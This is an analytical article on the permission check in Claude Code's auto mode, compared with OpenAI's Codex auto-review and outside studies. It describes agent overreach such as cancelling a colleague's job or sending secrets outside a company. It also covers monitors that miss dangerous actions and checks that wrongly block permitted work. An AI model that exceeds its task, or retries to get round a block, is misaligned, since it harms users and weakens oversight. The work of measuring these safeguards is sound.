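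Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with alert fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Each saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether people become more careful after catching one. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the testers or the check, although a check that blocked every command would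 have scored 100%.

People did much better in a different experiment. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the actions the tasks required.

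Overreach made up 39% of the actions in that experiment, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which probably explains some of the gap. But Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the gap comes from rarity.

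Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automatic check. Users chose which to use, though. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the business-software company Gusto describes returning to manual review for work on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as the automatic check does.

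### The two stages of the check

Claude Code uses the check in a setting called auto mode. The setting became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading a file, run without a check. For most others, including shell commands and web requests, a language model checks the action and can block it. Like Anthropic's screening of chats for weapons questions, this check has a first stage that uses little compute and a more thorough second stage.

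In the first stage, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. An action that passes the first stage never reaches the second. The second stage can therefore remove blocks but not add any, which lowers the false-positive rate and raises the share of dangers missed. Anthropic reports both effects:

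| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 employee tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 1,000 of every million checked actions are dangerous, then at these rates the second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks and lets through about 104 more dangerous actions. That is roughly 780 false blocks avoided for each extra miss, so the second stage is worthwhile if missing a dangerous action is less than 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. It also raises precision, the share of blocked actions that are dangerous, from about 1% to 17%. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the break-even ratio would be about 7,800.

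The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% block rate. It is based on nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% is based on about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, which gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, or somewhat wider because calls from the same session are not independent.

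Customers may also get more false blocks than Anthropic's employees do. By default, the check treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, so it could block routine work with a company's own servers and storage if the company hasn't listed them as trusted.

The model that makes the decision receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. It also tested a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's request is often the only evidence of whether a command is a mistake or what the user wanted in that session.

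### False blocks over a session

If false blocks are independent, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996^26). The table applies the same formula to the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Some tool calls skip the check, so the table shows results for checking every call and for checking half of them.

| Session length | Tool calls | Chance of a false block, all checked | Chance of a false block, half checked |
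|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 90th percentile | 176 | 51% | 30% |
| 99th percentile | 1,438 | 99.7% | 94% |

A check with a 0.4% false-positive rate would therefore wrongly block something in nearly all of the longest sessions, unless its false blocks cluster.

Vorwerck reports that one customer, Gusto, analyzed its own session transcripts since mid-May 2026 and found a denial in roughly 10% of them. This figure counts correct and mistaken denials together, so it can't establish Vorwerck's claim that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. A typical session with 26 checked actions would produce about the same rate if every denial were mistaken, but so could shorter sessions in which most denials were correct.

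### Recovery after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task, without trying to get round the decision. Anthropic says that a false positive therefore usually leads to a single retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user to step in.

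One false block may make another more likely, because an agent that still needs to restart a server may propose another version of the same command, and the check may block it for the same reason. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4%. But if each attempt after a false block had a 50% chance of also being blocked, one false block in four would lead to three in a row, and the user would be interrupted about once in every 1,000 harmless checked actions. The limit of 20 matters mainly in very long sessions, because 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions on average.

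Even when the agent recovers from a mistaken block, it may choose a slower or worse method, and a user who isn't watching may not notice. When Claude Code runs unattended, there is nobody to ask, so reaching either limit ends the task. Anthropic has also added categories of action that the check should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside the company. A mistaken block in one of these categories is harder to resolve, because explaining that the action is intended doesn't lift it.

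OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Instead, a separate reviewing agent checked them and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

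Those seven denials are 0.97% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the other 0.9% were correct denials, so that figure should not be treated as a false-positive rate.

### A test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the outside test, which they report in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks of four kinds: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but the request was sometimes vague about exactly which items to change. Each task included both items the user had authorised and similar ones the agent had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same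 name.

The researchers specified in advance which items each request covered, and a language model then judged every action that changed something. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%). It allows some kinds of action without a check, including 42 of these 111, so it blocked 31.9% of the 69 safe actions it checked.

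Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict the 0.4%, because the two tests used very different material. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from its employees' ordinary work, while the 128 tasks were hard negatives, with the permitted and forbidden items deliberately close together. That test also counted only actions that change something, which are more likely to look dangerous than a web search.

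The false-positive rate was 9.2% in low-impact settings, such as a queue for development jobs, and 34.8% in high-impact ones, such as live services. Restarting services accounted for 13 of the 22 false blocks. When the agent retried a blocked command, the test counted each attempt separately, so a few cases with many retries could raise the rate considerably.

Some of these blocks probably reflect Anthropic's policy rather than an error in applying it. The check treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples of a correct block, a user asks an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searches for the closest match and tries to cancel it. The check can't see the search results, so it can't confirm whose job the agent found. Ji and colleagues count a similar action as safe if the job belongs to the user and matches the request.

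The check also blocked only 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined on these tasks (29.7%), slightly below its rate for safe actions, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling whether the user had authorised an action. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 38 when nothing checked its actions, a difference small enough to be chance. The test covered one model, with one run per task, and Anthropic has changed the check since April 2026.

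A third set of harmless tasks gave a result in between. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 102 tasks that each asked the agent to run one of a project's own tools. Auto mode blocked the necessary command at least once in 3.9% of the tasks. This rate is per task rather than per action, and the researchers used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's to make the decisions, so it is only a rough guide to the product customers use.

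The formula for combining hard cases with ordinary ones shows how 0.4% and 31.9% can both be correct. If the check wrongly blocks 31.9% of ambiguous operations and no other harmless actions, an overall rate of 0.4% means that ambiguous operations make up about one in 80 of the harmless actions checked. If it also blocks some ordinary actions, that share is smaller. An engineer who spends the day on ambiguous operations, such as restarting live services and clearing out shared storage, could have a false-positive rate much closer to 31.9% than to 0.4%.
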